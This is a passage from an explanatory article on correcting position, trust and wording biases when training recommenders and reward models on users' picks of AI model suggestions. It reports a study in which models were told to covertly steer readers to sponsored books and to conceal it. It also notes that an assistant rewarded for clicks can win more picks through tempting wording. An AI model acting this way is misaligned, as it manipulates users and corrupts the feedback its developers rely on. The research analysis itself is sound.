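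These accuracy figures may not carry over to recommendations. The students' questions had correct answers, so an outside judge could tell which result was more relevant, but an outsider can't judge in the same way whether a user would prefer Thai food or ramen.

### Does being first matter as much in a chat?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a situation similar to the dinner example. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some readers used an ordinary search page. Others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading language models and retrieved five books at a time.

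The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling readers in most groups. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and readers would have picked one about 20% of the time if presentation hadn't mattered. Each reader saw one of five versions.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Readers who picked one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
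| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books readers named as promoted were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias count as zero.

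The top two rows show the effect of position alone. The search result is not significantly different from the 20% expected by chance. The chat result is above 20%, but not significantly different from the search result. So putting a book first in the chat gained it perhaps 7 percentage points over chance, much less than the Google experiment might suggest. This may be because people care more about their own taste when choosing a novel than when looking up a fact.

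Two other studies also found little effect of order. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to choose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. ChatGPT sorted the catalogue by general appeal for some participants and by likely personal relevance for others, and a third group saw a random order. The researchers measured how unusual and how varied each person's choices were. The only significant difference was that people who saw the personalised order made slightly less unusual choices than those who saw the random one.

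This is weaker evidence against position bias than it appears, because Matz and colleagues didn't test whether an item gets more picks when it is nearer the top. If moving a Thai restaurant up the list took picks from an equally popular restaurant, neither of their measures would change. Their participants could also browse the whole catalogue and revise a long list of choices before submitting it, while someone choosing from five restaurants may stop at the first good one.

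*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) mainly tests how language models choose products but includes a group of people for comparison. Order changed the people's choices by 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, since the 9.4-point effect of a lower price wasn't significant either. Order affected some of the models far more. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was biased against it by 35. A developer who tests a list on users simulated by a language model may therefore measure a position bias that real users don't have.

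A small advantage can grow if the system uses earlier picks to order its recommendations. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Eight groups could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, while a ninth group saw no counts. Success was more unequal and harder to predict when the counts were visible, especially when the page listed the songs in order of popularity. A later reanalysis found that songs people liked without seeing the counts tended to recover as choices accumulated. An assistant with few users in a given town may never collect enough picks for that to happen.

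### When the assistant argues for an item

In the book experiment, wording had a much larger effect than position. The persuasive chat had the same layout as the neutral one, but Salvi and colleagues instructed the model to steer readers towards the sponsored books. The share of readers who picked a sponsored book rose from 26.8% to 61.2%, with no significant differences between the five models.

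Suppose a developer fitted a multinomial logit to those picks, treating each as a choice from five books. The sponsored book gets 61.2% of the picks and the other four get 9.7% each, so the model would give the sponsored book a utility about 1.8 higher than the rest. With neutral descriptions, the gap would be about 0.4. The researchers assigned the sponsorship at random, so both gaps come entirely from the presentation, but the model would include them in its estimates of the books' utility.

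A warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book reduced the share of readers who picked a sponsored book only to 55.5%, which is not a statistically significant drop. Instructions to hide the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice. In that group, 40.7% still picked a sponsored book, and only about 15% reported any bias.

To test whether readers wanted the books they had chosen, the researchers let each reader keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the five groups. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3 points in the neutral chat group. The fall of 1 point in the search group wasn't significant.

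Persuaded readers valued their books as much as other readers did, and Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that the persuasion created real conviction. That is reasonable, but about two-thirds of readers in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. If most readers cared so little about their picks, persuasion had little room to lower the value they placed on them. The chat groups also enjoyed the experience more than the search group did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it soon.

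The models praised sponsored books in superlatives and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one than about the others. But the best predictors of a user picking a sponsored book were caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation. Praise was also so common that the researchers had little chance of detecting its effect.

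If caveats do work this way, they also undermine the skip-above rule. Suppose the assistant writes that the first restaurant "can be slow on Fridays" and the second is "fine if you're nearby", then describes the Thai place warmly, and the user opens the Thai place. Under the rule, this counts as a preference for the Thai place over the two restaurants above it, even though the assistant's wording steered the user away from both. Skip-above was designed to account for users' trust in the order and doesn't correct for slanted descriptions.

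Wording can change what people pick even when the assistant stays accurate. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people what they wanted in an instant coffee or a hotel, then recommended items that matched. Some items had an environmental credential, such as recyclable packaging. The researchers randomised the items' order and varied only the explanations, which a language model wrote.

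Explanations that only stated the credential had almost no effect on choices compared with explanations that omitted it. When the model presented the same credential as a benefit, for example by telling people that their choice would help reduce landfill waste, 69% picked a sustainable item. When it mentioned that other customers had chosen the item for its packaging, 67% did. The effect would probably be smaller on a real booking site, because Halimeh and colleagues had removed brand names, prices and ratings, which left participants with little else to go on. Still, an assistant chooses between wordings like "has a Green Key certificate" and "helps preserve the planet" in every description it writes.

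### Answers that name a favourite

Commercial assistants often go beyond describing the options. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted each of 117 real product questions three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries at the top of some search pages). Among answers that recommended a product or brand, ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person 79% of the time, with phrases like "my pick right now is", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called a product the "best" in 73% of these answers, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%.

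The audit looked only at answers, so it can't show how many users follow ChatGPT's favourite. But if trust bias exists when a search engine merely lists a result first, an explicit endorsement could strengthen it. Endorsements also make picks hard to compare across assistants, because a user who opens the third restaurant overrules a recommendation only if the assistant has said something like "I'd go for the first" rather than just listing the options.

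Many answers also sort products into categories, such as the best cheap option or the best for travel. ChatGPT did this in 71% of its answers that made recommendations. If the assistant labels the Thai place "best for a quick meal", the user may have picked it because they were in a hurry, and might have picked any restaurant with that label.

A summary can influence people before they reach the options. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers rewrote the summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

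The summaries had more influence when they came first. In the researchers' fitted model, a negative summary lowered people's opinion by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when read before the reviews, but by only 0.6 when read afterwards. A positive summary raised it by about 0.3 points when read before and 0.2 when read afterwards. The actual reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues measured attitudes and stated willingness to buy the product for a friend, so their study doesn't show how much placement changes real picks.

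Participants also underestimated this influence. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it moved their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%. Asking users whether an assistant's description swayed them is therefore unreliable.

Placing an AI answer above a list is also associated with fewer picks from the list. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview but on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of those visits. Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway, but the difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this.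 The data are observational, so they can't prove the overviews caused the lower click rate.

### What a pick measures when the assistant wrote the description

One way to represent all this is to split the utility that drives a pick into three parts:

$$v_i = u_i + b_i + w_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the restaurant's own appeal to the user, $b_i$ is the boost from its place in the list, and $w_i$ is the effect of the assistant's wording, including any endorsement. Picks depend on the total, $v_i$. If the assistant always lists the Thai place third and describes it the same way, we can't tell from the picks how much each part contributes, however many picks we collect.

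Randomising the order can help to separate $b_i$ from the other terms, but it doesn't separate $w_i$, because each description moves with its restaurant. Position and wording also tend to be correlated, since an assistant that rates a restaurant highly is likely to list it early and describe it favourably.

Removing the whole effect of wording would be a mistake, though, because wording can change a pick by helping the user choose well. For example, a user who wants to sit outside might pick the Thai place because the assistant mentioned its outdoor tables. A better test is whether the user would make the same pick after learning everything relevant that the assistant knew about all five restaurants. The second keep-or-cash offer in the book experiment was a partial version of this test, since readers learned about the sponsorship but nothing new about the alternatives.

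Search engines had a milder version of this problem. Google described each result mainly with the page's title and an extract from its text, and even these descriptions could mislead. In the second group of students, the skip-above rule agreed with the judges 83% of the time when they assessed descriptions and 78% when they assessed the pages themselves, although the difference wasn't significant. An assistant writes its own descriptions. If it is rewarded for picks, it can get more reward by finding a better restaurant or by describing the same one more temptingly, and clicks don't distinguish the two.

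The click on the Thai place is therefore evidence about the restaurant as it was presented, third on the list, in those words, beside those four alternatives. A developer can reasonably use it to predict what similar users would do if they saw the same answer again. To learn about the restaurant itself, the developer needs picks made when it was described differently, or evidence from after the meal.

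A developer should also store the full text of the answer with each pick, because the assistant may not write it the same way twice. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named in either of two answers appeared in both. That figure is somewhat too low, since they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. But a developer who logs only "Thai restaurant, position three, clicked" loses the wording and perhaps the alternatives, and can't reliably recover them by asking the assistant again.

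## Correcting for how the options were presented

A developer who knows how much attention each place in a list gets can adjust the picks to account for it. The usual starting point is the examination model, which assumes that a user picks an item if they notice it and then want it:

$$P(\text{pick}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{want, once noticed})$$

Suppose users notice the first restaurant on the dinner list 80% of the time and the Thai place, in third, 40% of the time. Per 100 showings, the first restaurant gets 24 picks and the Thai place gets 16. When users notice the first restaurant, they pick it 24/80 = 30% of the time, compared with 16/40 = 40% for the Thai place. The first restaurant got more picks only because more people saw it, so the Thai place should rank above it.

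This correction assumes that the chance of noticing an item depends only on its position, and that position doesn't affect the choice once the user has noticed the item. The model also treats each restaurant separately, whereas in a multinomial logit the five compete for one pick. If a very good restaurant in first position takes most of the picks, the Thai restaurant will look worse than it is, and dividing by the chance of being noticed won't fix that.

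### Inverse propensity weighting

The same division also works on single picks, which helps when no two users see the same list. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) count each click as 1 divided by its propensity, which here is the probability that the user noticed the item. A pick in first place counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 picks and a pick in third as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The 24 first-place picks then add up to 30 and the 16 third-place picks to 40, as before.

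The method is unbiased (its estimates are right on average) because the propensity cancels out. If users notice a restaurant with probability $p$ and want it with probability $r$, they pick it with probability $p \times r$. Each pick counts as $1/p$, so the average credit per showing is $r$. This requires the right value of $p$, which must be above zero. If users never notice the tenth restaurant, there are no picks to weight, so we can't estimate whether they would have liked it.

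Joachims and colleagues use the weights to judge rankings that users haven't seen yet. A good ranking puts the results people want near the top, so they add up the places of the wanted results and look for the lowest total. The log doesn't show everything a user wanted, but the weighted clicks give an estimate of the average total over $n$ searches:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{picks}} \frac{\text{place in the new ranking}}{p}$$

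If a new ranking moved the Thai place from third to first, the user's pick would add 1/0.4 = 2.5 to the sum instead of 3/0.4 = 7.5. The sum leaves out restaurants the user didn't pick, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether the user rejected them or never saw them.

A developer can estimate the propensities by swapping the positions of two items for a random sample of users. Suppose the Thai restaurant gets 16 picks per 100 showings in third position and 32 in first. The restaurant is the same, so under the examination model users must notice the third position half as often as the first. The developer needs only this ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

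Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21, and estimated that users noticed the least visible position about 12% as often as the top one. They then trained a ranking on three weeks of weighted clicks. In a live comparison with the engine's hand-tuned ranking, theirs won 87 searches, lost 48 and tied 83. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences were statistically significant.

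Some search engineers avoid swapping results. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) starts from an algorithm that learns the propensities and the ranking together from ordinary logs, but suggests that invalid clicks and malicious attacks may disrupt the learning on real data. It instead uses fixed weights based on how often people click in each place, rising from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. Because better results tend to be higher up, these click rates reflect quality as well as attention, which swapping results would separate.

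### When small propensities cause trouble

A pick in a place that few users notice gets a large weight, which makes the estimates unstable. Suppose 40% of users want a restaurant once they notice it. If it is shown 100 times in a place that 40% of users notice, the estimate of how many want it will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. In a place that only 4% notice, the typical error is about 31 points, because the estimate depends on one or two picks that each count as 25.

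Clipping replaces every propensity below some threshold with the threshold itself. With a threshold of 10%, each of those picks counts as 10 instead of 25. This makes the estimates vary much less but also biases them, lowering their average to 16%, far below the true 40%.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, this trade was worthwhile when clicks were scarce. Without clipping, the weighted method did worse on small datasets than ignoring position bias. With more clicks, the weighted method approached the quality of a ranking trained on complete human judgments, while the method that ignored position bias stopped improving. Overestimating a small propensity did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot, so a developer who is unsure is safer guessing high.

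The method also worked when some clicks were random mistakes. Weighting still beat ignoring the bias even when almost 60% of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant results. But weighting works only if people click on unwanted items at the same rate in every place where they notice them, which isn't the case when there is trust bias.

### Why trust bias needs a subtraction

The examination model attributes all of a position's advantage to attention, so it can't explain why the Google students favoured the first result over the second, which they looked at about as often. In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) use a model in which people sometimes pick an item they don't want because they trust the ranking, more often near the top.

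Suppose everyone who notices a restaurant they want picks it. In first place, 20% of people who notice a restaurant they don't want also pick it out of trust, while in third place nobody does. The picks per 100 showings would be:

| | In first place | In third place |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant everyone wants | 80 | 40 |
| A restaurant nobody wants | 16 | 0 |

For the restaurant everyone wants, counting each first-place pick half as much as a third-place pick makes the two places equal. For the restaurant nobody wants, no weight can do this, because 16 picks times any positive number is still more than zero. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that propensity weighting cannot remove trust bias unless trust raises the picks of wanted and unwanted items by the same proportion, which they consider too unlikely to matter in practice. Their proof contradicts the 2016 paper's suggestion that its propensities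 could be extended to cover trust.

Their solution is to subtract the picks that come from trust before dividing:

$$r = \frac{c - \beta}{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the observed pick rate, $\beta$ is the pick rate in that position for an item nobody wants, and $\alpha$ is how much higher the rate would be if everyone wanted it. In first position, $\beta$ is 0.16 and $\alpha$ is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64. The first restaurant's 24 picks per 100 now imply that (0.24 − 0.16)/0.64 = 12.5% of users want it, instead of 30%. The estimate for the Thai restaurant stays at 40%. Unlike ordinary weighting, this method also requires data on when an item was shown but not picked, because each such showing in first position counts as −0.25.

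In simulations, this correction came closer to the best possible ranking than weighting did. The simulations based the amount of trust on estimates from real searches, but their users behaved exactly as the correction assumes. A developer would also have to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every place, and users' trust may change as the assistant improves.

### FairPairs: swapping neighbours at random

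A developer can avoid measuring trust by ensuring that two restaurants benefit from it equally often. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) does this with an algorithm called FairPairs.

Radlinski and Joachims wanted to fix a flaw in the skip-above rule. The rule only ever produces preferences for a lower result over a higher one, so a system could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. An earlier search engine they built, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005), had an extra constraint that favoured the original order when there was no other evidence.

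For a list of five restaurants, FairPairs works as follows:

1. Toss a coin to choose how to pair neighbours. One option pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The other pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth.
2. Toss another coin for each pair, and swap its two restaurants if it comes up heads.
3. Show the resulting list and record the picks.
4. If the user picks the lower restaurant in a pair, count a vote for it over the one above. Ignore picks of the upper restaurant.

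Swapping neighbours in the list moves no restaurant by more than one place. Suppose that, over many lists, users pick the Thai place 12% of the time when it appears just below a pizzeria, and the pizzeria 9% of the time when it appears just below the Thai place. Each restaurant was in the same position when its picks were counted, so attention and trust helped both equally, and the difference favours the Thai place. Radlinski and Joachims count only picks of the lower item because people usually read downwards and may not have seen the item below the one they clicked.

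The method assumes that the chance of a click depends only on how relevant the results are, not on which results they are. This would fail if users skipped a restaurant because they already knew it, or if a restaurant had a misleadingly attractive description. The method also assumes that an item's chance of a click rises more when that item becomes more relevant than when the item above it improves by the same amount.

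Under these assumptions, they prove that the more relevant item in a pair gets more clicks from the lower place, provided that the order of the pair doesn't affect what else is on the list. To see why, let $f(a, b)$ be the chance of a click on a lower item of relevance $b$ when the item above has relevance $a$. For a good item $G$ and a worse one $W$:

$$f(W, G) - f(G, W) = [f(W, G) - f(W, W)] - [f(G, W) - f(W, W)]$$

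The first bracket is the effect of improving the lower item, and the second is the effect of improving the item above it. The second assumption makes the first bracket larger, so the good item wins. They also prove that, with enough data on every pair, a learner that minimises disagreement with the votes will find the ideal ranking if there is one.

To check the second assumption, Radlinski and Joachims ran FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for the arXiv collection of research articles, recording 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. They had no relevance judgments, so they sometimes swapped the fiftieth result with one of the top eight, assuming the fiftieth was usually less relevant. As expected, people clicked the lower item in a pair less often when it was the original fiftieth result. Replacing the upper item with the fiftieth result also slightly reduced clicks on the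 lower one, perhaps because a bad result made people give up, but this effect was much smaller, so the assumption held.

The fiftieth result is an easy case, though. Restaurants on a good shortlist will be much closer in quality, so FairPairs would need many more showings to tell them apart.

### Interleaving: mixing two recommenders' lists

Developers often want to know which of two recommenders is better. The standard method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one system and compares the results. Interleaving instead mixes both systems' lists into one and counts how many picks each system gets. *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2017) describes a common version in which the systems take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining item, and each pick counts for the system that added it.

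Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe a variant that Airbnb uses. Adapted to dinner, suppose two recommenders produce these lists:

| Place | Recommender A | Recommender B | List the user sees | Who gets credit for a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ramen bar | Pizzeria | Ramen bar | A |
| 2 | Pizzeria | Thai place | Pizzeria | B |
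| 3 | Thai place | Ramen bar | Thai place | Neither |
| 4 | Steakhouse | Curry house | Steakhouse | A |
| 5 | Tapas bar | Fish restaurant | Curry house | B |

A coin toss decides whether recommender A or B goes first. Each recommender then offers its highest-ranked restaurant that isn't yet on the list. If the two restaurants differ, both go on the list as a competing pair, with A's on top if A won the toss. If they are the same, the restaurant goes on the list once and clicks on it count for neither recommender. Each recommender goes first about half the time, so someone who clicked at random would favour neither on average.

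If the user picks the Thai restaurant here, neither recommender gets credit, even though B ranked it second and A ranked it third. Critics of interleaving have objected to cases like this. Zhang and colleagues found that such small differences in rank hardly matter at Airbnb, where ignoring differences of up to two positions made another of their measures agree slightly better with A/B tests. A difference of two positions may matter more on a list of only five restaurants.

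Interleaving needs less data than an A/B test because the same person chooses between the two systems, so differences between users matter less. At Airbnb it needed about a fiftieth of the traffic and agreed with the A/B test on which system was better in 82% of 29 comparisons. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a sixtyfold gain in sensitivity across ten experiments. But interleaving is better at showing which system is ahead than at measuring by how much. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that team-draft interleaving can misstate the true difference in click rates.

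Interleaving can also give the wrong answer when a list is meant to work as a whole. One Airbnb ranker gave up some likely bookings to serve a second goal. It did not reduce bookings in an A/B test but looked much worse in interleaving, because users could see its listings next to more bookable ones from the other system. Interleaving could similarly underrate an assistant that suggests one cheap restaurant, one nearby and one for a special occasion.

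In such cases, Airbnb instead produces both lists but shows only one. If the user books something that the hidden list would have placed much lower, the system that produced the visible list gets credit. This suits a chat assistant better than splicing two written answers together, which would produce a muddled response. But the method only works if the hidden list also contains the item, and ChatGPT's answers to the same product question often had few products in common.

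### What a developer can randomise in a chat

If an assistant shows restaurants as separate cards, a developer can shuffle them as easily as search results, but recommendations written as a paragraph are harder to reorder. "If that one's full, try the ramen bar next door" makes no sense once the ramen bar comes first, and asking the assistant to rewrite the paragraph in a new order may also change the descriptions.

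Shuffling cards doesn't isolate the effect of their wording, but a developer could isolate it by writing two accurate descriptions of each restaurant and choosing between them at random, independently of the order. Five restaurants would then have 120 orders and 32 combinations of descriptions, or 3,840 versions of the answer. If the effects of order and wording add up, the developer can estimate them from a small fraction of these versions. But users may react differently to warm praise for the restaurant listed first than for the one listed fifth, and finding that out takes more data. Randomising endorsements is also questionable, since an assistant shouldn't choose at random which restaurant to call its favourite.

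*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed ByteDance chat assistant that faced both problems. The assistant suggests three questions the user could ask next. Users favoured the first suggestion, so the developers trained their reward model only on clicks on the second or third, treating an earlier suggestion as the rejected option. This is the skip-above rule again, with the same flaw. They also found that users had distinct preferences between slightly different phrasings of almost the same suggestion. The finished system raised the click rate by 34% in live tests, but it included many other changes, so it is unclear how much this correction contributed.

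Removing position bias may not be enough if individual clicks are also very noisy. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), training on raw pairs of clicked and unclicked suggestions lowered the click rate, while training on predicted click rates raised it. The paper attributes the drop to the randomness of individual clicks.

Another approach is to randomise whole answers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave programmers two code completions from different models, one above the other in random order, and counted whichever they accepted as the winner. Neither completion appeared until both were ready, so that the faster model wouldn't have an advantage. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) randomly assigned users of a live assistant to one of five suggestion systems for a week. Designs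 like these can show which system's answers people prefer, but they can't separate a preference for the items from the effect of their wording.

Statistical adjustment can remove part of the effect of presentation. Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one, adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B))$$

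Here $\beta$ is each chatbot's strength, $z$ describes the style of its answer, and $\gamma$ measures how much style affects votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same method, with $z$ covering the answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. It reports that the adjusted ranking has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding out what people would prefer if every answer had the same style, and finds that length mattered most.

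The adjustment is weaker than randomising the styles. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and adjusting for length then removes some of the credit it deserves. Counting bold passages also wouldn't detect an assistant that warns users about every restaurant except one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies a similar adjustment to votes on a French site, cautions against reading the remaining score as "pure skill".

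The other options on the list also affect what a user picks. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had language models judge sets of three answers and found that a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. This is the same pattern as the red-bus problem, though the effect was small, and weaker within a single prompt. If an assistant sometimes lists three restaurants and sometimes six, or adds a second Thai place, the developer needs to vary the number and mix of options as well. Otherwise a restaurant's score will partly reflect which others it usually appears with.

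Even after correcting users' picks for position bias, a developer can reintroduce it through the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested was sensitive to where the correct answer appeared in a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28%. A developer should therefore also shuffle the lists that the reward model scores.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on clicks and copies. They found that propensity methods predicted preferences better than training on the raw signals, but these methods treated answers without a recorded signal as bad. A method that dropped this assumption predicted preferences even better on all three datasets.

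### When the assistant names only one restaurant

If an assistant recommends a single restaurant, a developer can't shuffle the order but can randomise which of several suitable restaurants it names. The developer then knows the exact probability of naming each one and can use it in place of the propensity. Similarly, *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) collects votes comparing games built by coding agents and weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that match-up.

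The weights matter when the probability of recommending an option differs between users. Suppose 100 people ask for something spicy and 100 don't. The assistant recommends the Thai place to 80 of the first group, of whom 40 accept, and to 20 of the second, of whom 2 accept. The raw acceptance rate is 42%, but 80% of the people it counts asked for spicy food. Dividing each group's acceptances by its probability of getting the recommendation gives 40/0.8 + 2/0.2 = 60 acceptances out of 200, or 30%, the expected rate if the assistant recommended the Thai place to everyone.

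Assistants already vary their answers without deliberate experiments. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites an audit that found a 33% inconsistency in whether Google's AI Overviews appeared for a given query. To treat such variation as an experiment, a developer would need to know how likely each version was and be sure that the version shown didn't depend on something about the user that also affected their pick.

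Randomisation gives some users a worse recommendation. Airbnb once tested a ranker that moved a random listing to the top, and bookings fell. Swapping neighbouring results does less harm than shuffling the whole list, and Joachims and colleagues needed swaps only for the small share of searches used to estimate propensities. An assistant that names a different restaurant could do more harm, because users may not see the better one at all. If 40% of users would be happy with the assistant's first choice and 30% with its second, naming the second in a tenth of conversations would leave one more user in every hundred unhappy.

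Users lose much less when the assistant randomises between restaurants of nearly equal quality, but finding out which is better takes longer. By a common rule of thumb for planning experiments, it takes about 360 recommendations of each restaurant to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 30% one, and about 9,500 to distinguish 40% from 38%. A neighbourhood restaurant may never be recommended that often, so a developer may have to pool the picks of similar restaurants or accept not knowing which of the two is better.

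## What it means when no pick is recorded

The corrections so far all start from picks, but many answers lead to no recorded pick. If a user reads the assistant's five recommendations and closes the window, a developer who scores this as a failure is guessing. The user may have got everything they needed, since an answer that includes the Thai restaurant's address and opening hours leaves little reason to open its link. Or they may have searched for the restaurant by name later and booked a table on its own site.

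The examination model from the previous section allows for restaurants the user never noticed, but it doesn't cover a user who noticed the Thai place, liked it, and did nothing the log could record.

### Splitting a copy into satisfaction and action

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose for training reward models on copies and clicks, is designed for this situation. It treats each recorded copy as the product of two yes-or-no facts:

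$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the log records a copy, $Y^*$ is 1 if the answer satisfied the user, and $T$ is 1 if the user would act on a satisfying answer. A copy is recorded only when both $Y^*$ and $T$ are 1. If users are satisfied with probability $r$ and act with probability $p$ (the propensity), the copy rate is $r \times p$. This assumes satisfaction and willingness to act are independent for any given question and answer. It would fail if, for example, people in a hurry were both harder to please and less likely to copy anything.

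Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with a certain kind of answer, and the propensity to copy is 30%. Every answer then falls into one of four groups:

| Group | Satisfied? | Would copy a good answer? | Copy in the log? | Share of all answers | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% | 0% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 42% | 51% |
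| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 12% | 15% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 28% | 34% |

The word "active" is slightly misleading, because users who are both negative and active don't do anything visible. They didn't copy this answer, but they would have copied a good one. Users who are negative and passive were also dissatisfied, but they wouldn't have copied a good answer either, so the answer's quality doesn't explain why they didn't copy it.

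Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user was satisfied when the log shows no copy:

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{r(1-p)}{1-rp} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.18} \approx 51\%$$

The missing copy lowers the estimated chance that the user was satisfied only from 60% to about 51%. Out of every 100 answers, 82 go uncopied, and a developer who scored all 82 as failures would be wrong about 42 of them. A missing copy is much stronger evidence when satisfied users nearly always copy the answer. If they copied 90% of the time, a missing copy would lower the estimate from 60% to 13%.

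### How ImplicitRM learns from uncopied answers

In practice the developer doesn't know $r$ or $p$ and expects both to vary from answer to answer. ImplicitRM estimates them together:

1. A language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. Its own weights stay fixed.
2. Two small neural networks read that list. One estimates satisfaction and the other estimates propensity.
3. The method uses the two estimates to calculate the probability of each group. A copied answer is certain to be positive and active, while an uncopied answer gets a probability for each of the other three groups.
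4. Training moves the satisfaction network's estimate towards the combined probability of the two positive groups, and the propensity network's estimate towards that of the two active groups.
5. The method recalculates the group probabilities with the updated networks and repeats.

If the networks currently estimate 60% satisfaction and 30% propensity for an answer that the user doesn't copy, the targets are 51% for satisfaction and 15% for propensity, so both estimates fall a little. Both targets are 100% for a copied answer, so both estimates rise.

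If the estimates are right, these movements cancel out. Among 100 answers, 18 have a satisfaction target of 100% and 82 have a target of 51.2%, so the average target is 60%. This is essentially why Wang and colleagues can prove that the method is unbiased, meaning that the satisfaction network's training loss equals, on average, the loss a developer would calculate if they knew every user's true satisfaction.

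The theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Calculating the true ones requires the true satisfaction rate, which is what the developer wanted to learn. The theorem therefore shows that the method has the right target once its estimates are correct, but not that training will reach that target from a wrong starting point.

### Why real logs can't separate the two factors

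Suppose the method starts with estimates of 50% for both satisfaction and propensity, and 18% of answers get copied. An uncopied answer then has a satisfaction target of 0.25/0.75, or 33%. Averaging over copied and uncopied answers gives a satisfaction estimate of 45%. The next round gives 44%, and the estimate settles at about 42%. The propensity estimate follows the same path because the two started out equal. Since 42% of 42% is about 18%, these estimates match the logged copy rate perfectly, even though the true values are 60% and 30%.

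Any two values that multiply to 18%, such as 90% and 20%, would fit the copy rate equally well. More answers of the same kind would make the estimate of the copy rate more precise, but they would not determine the two factors behind it.

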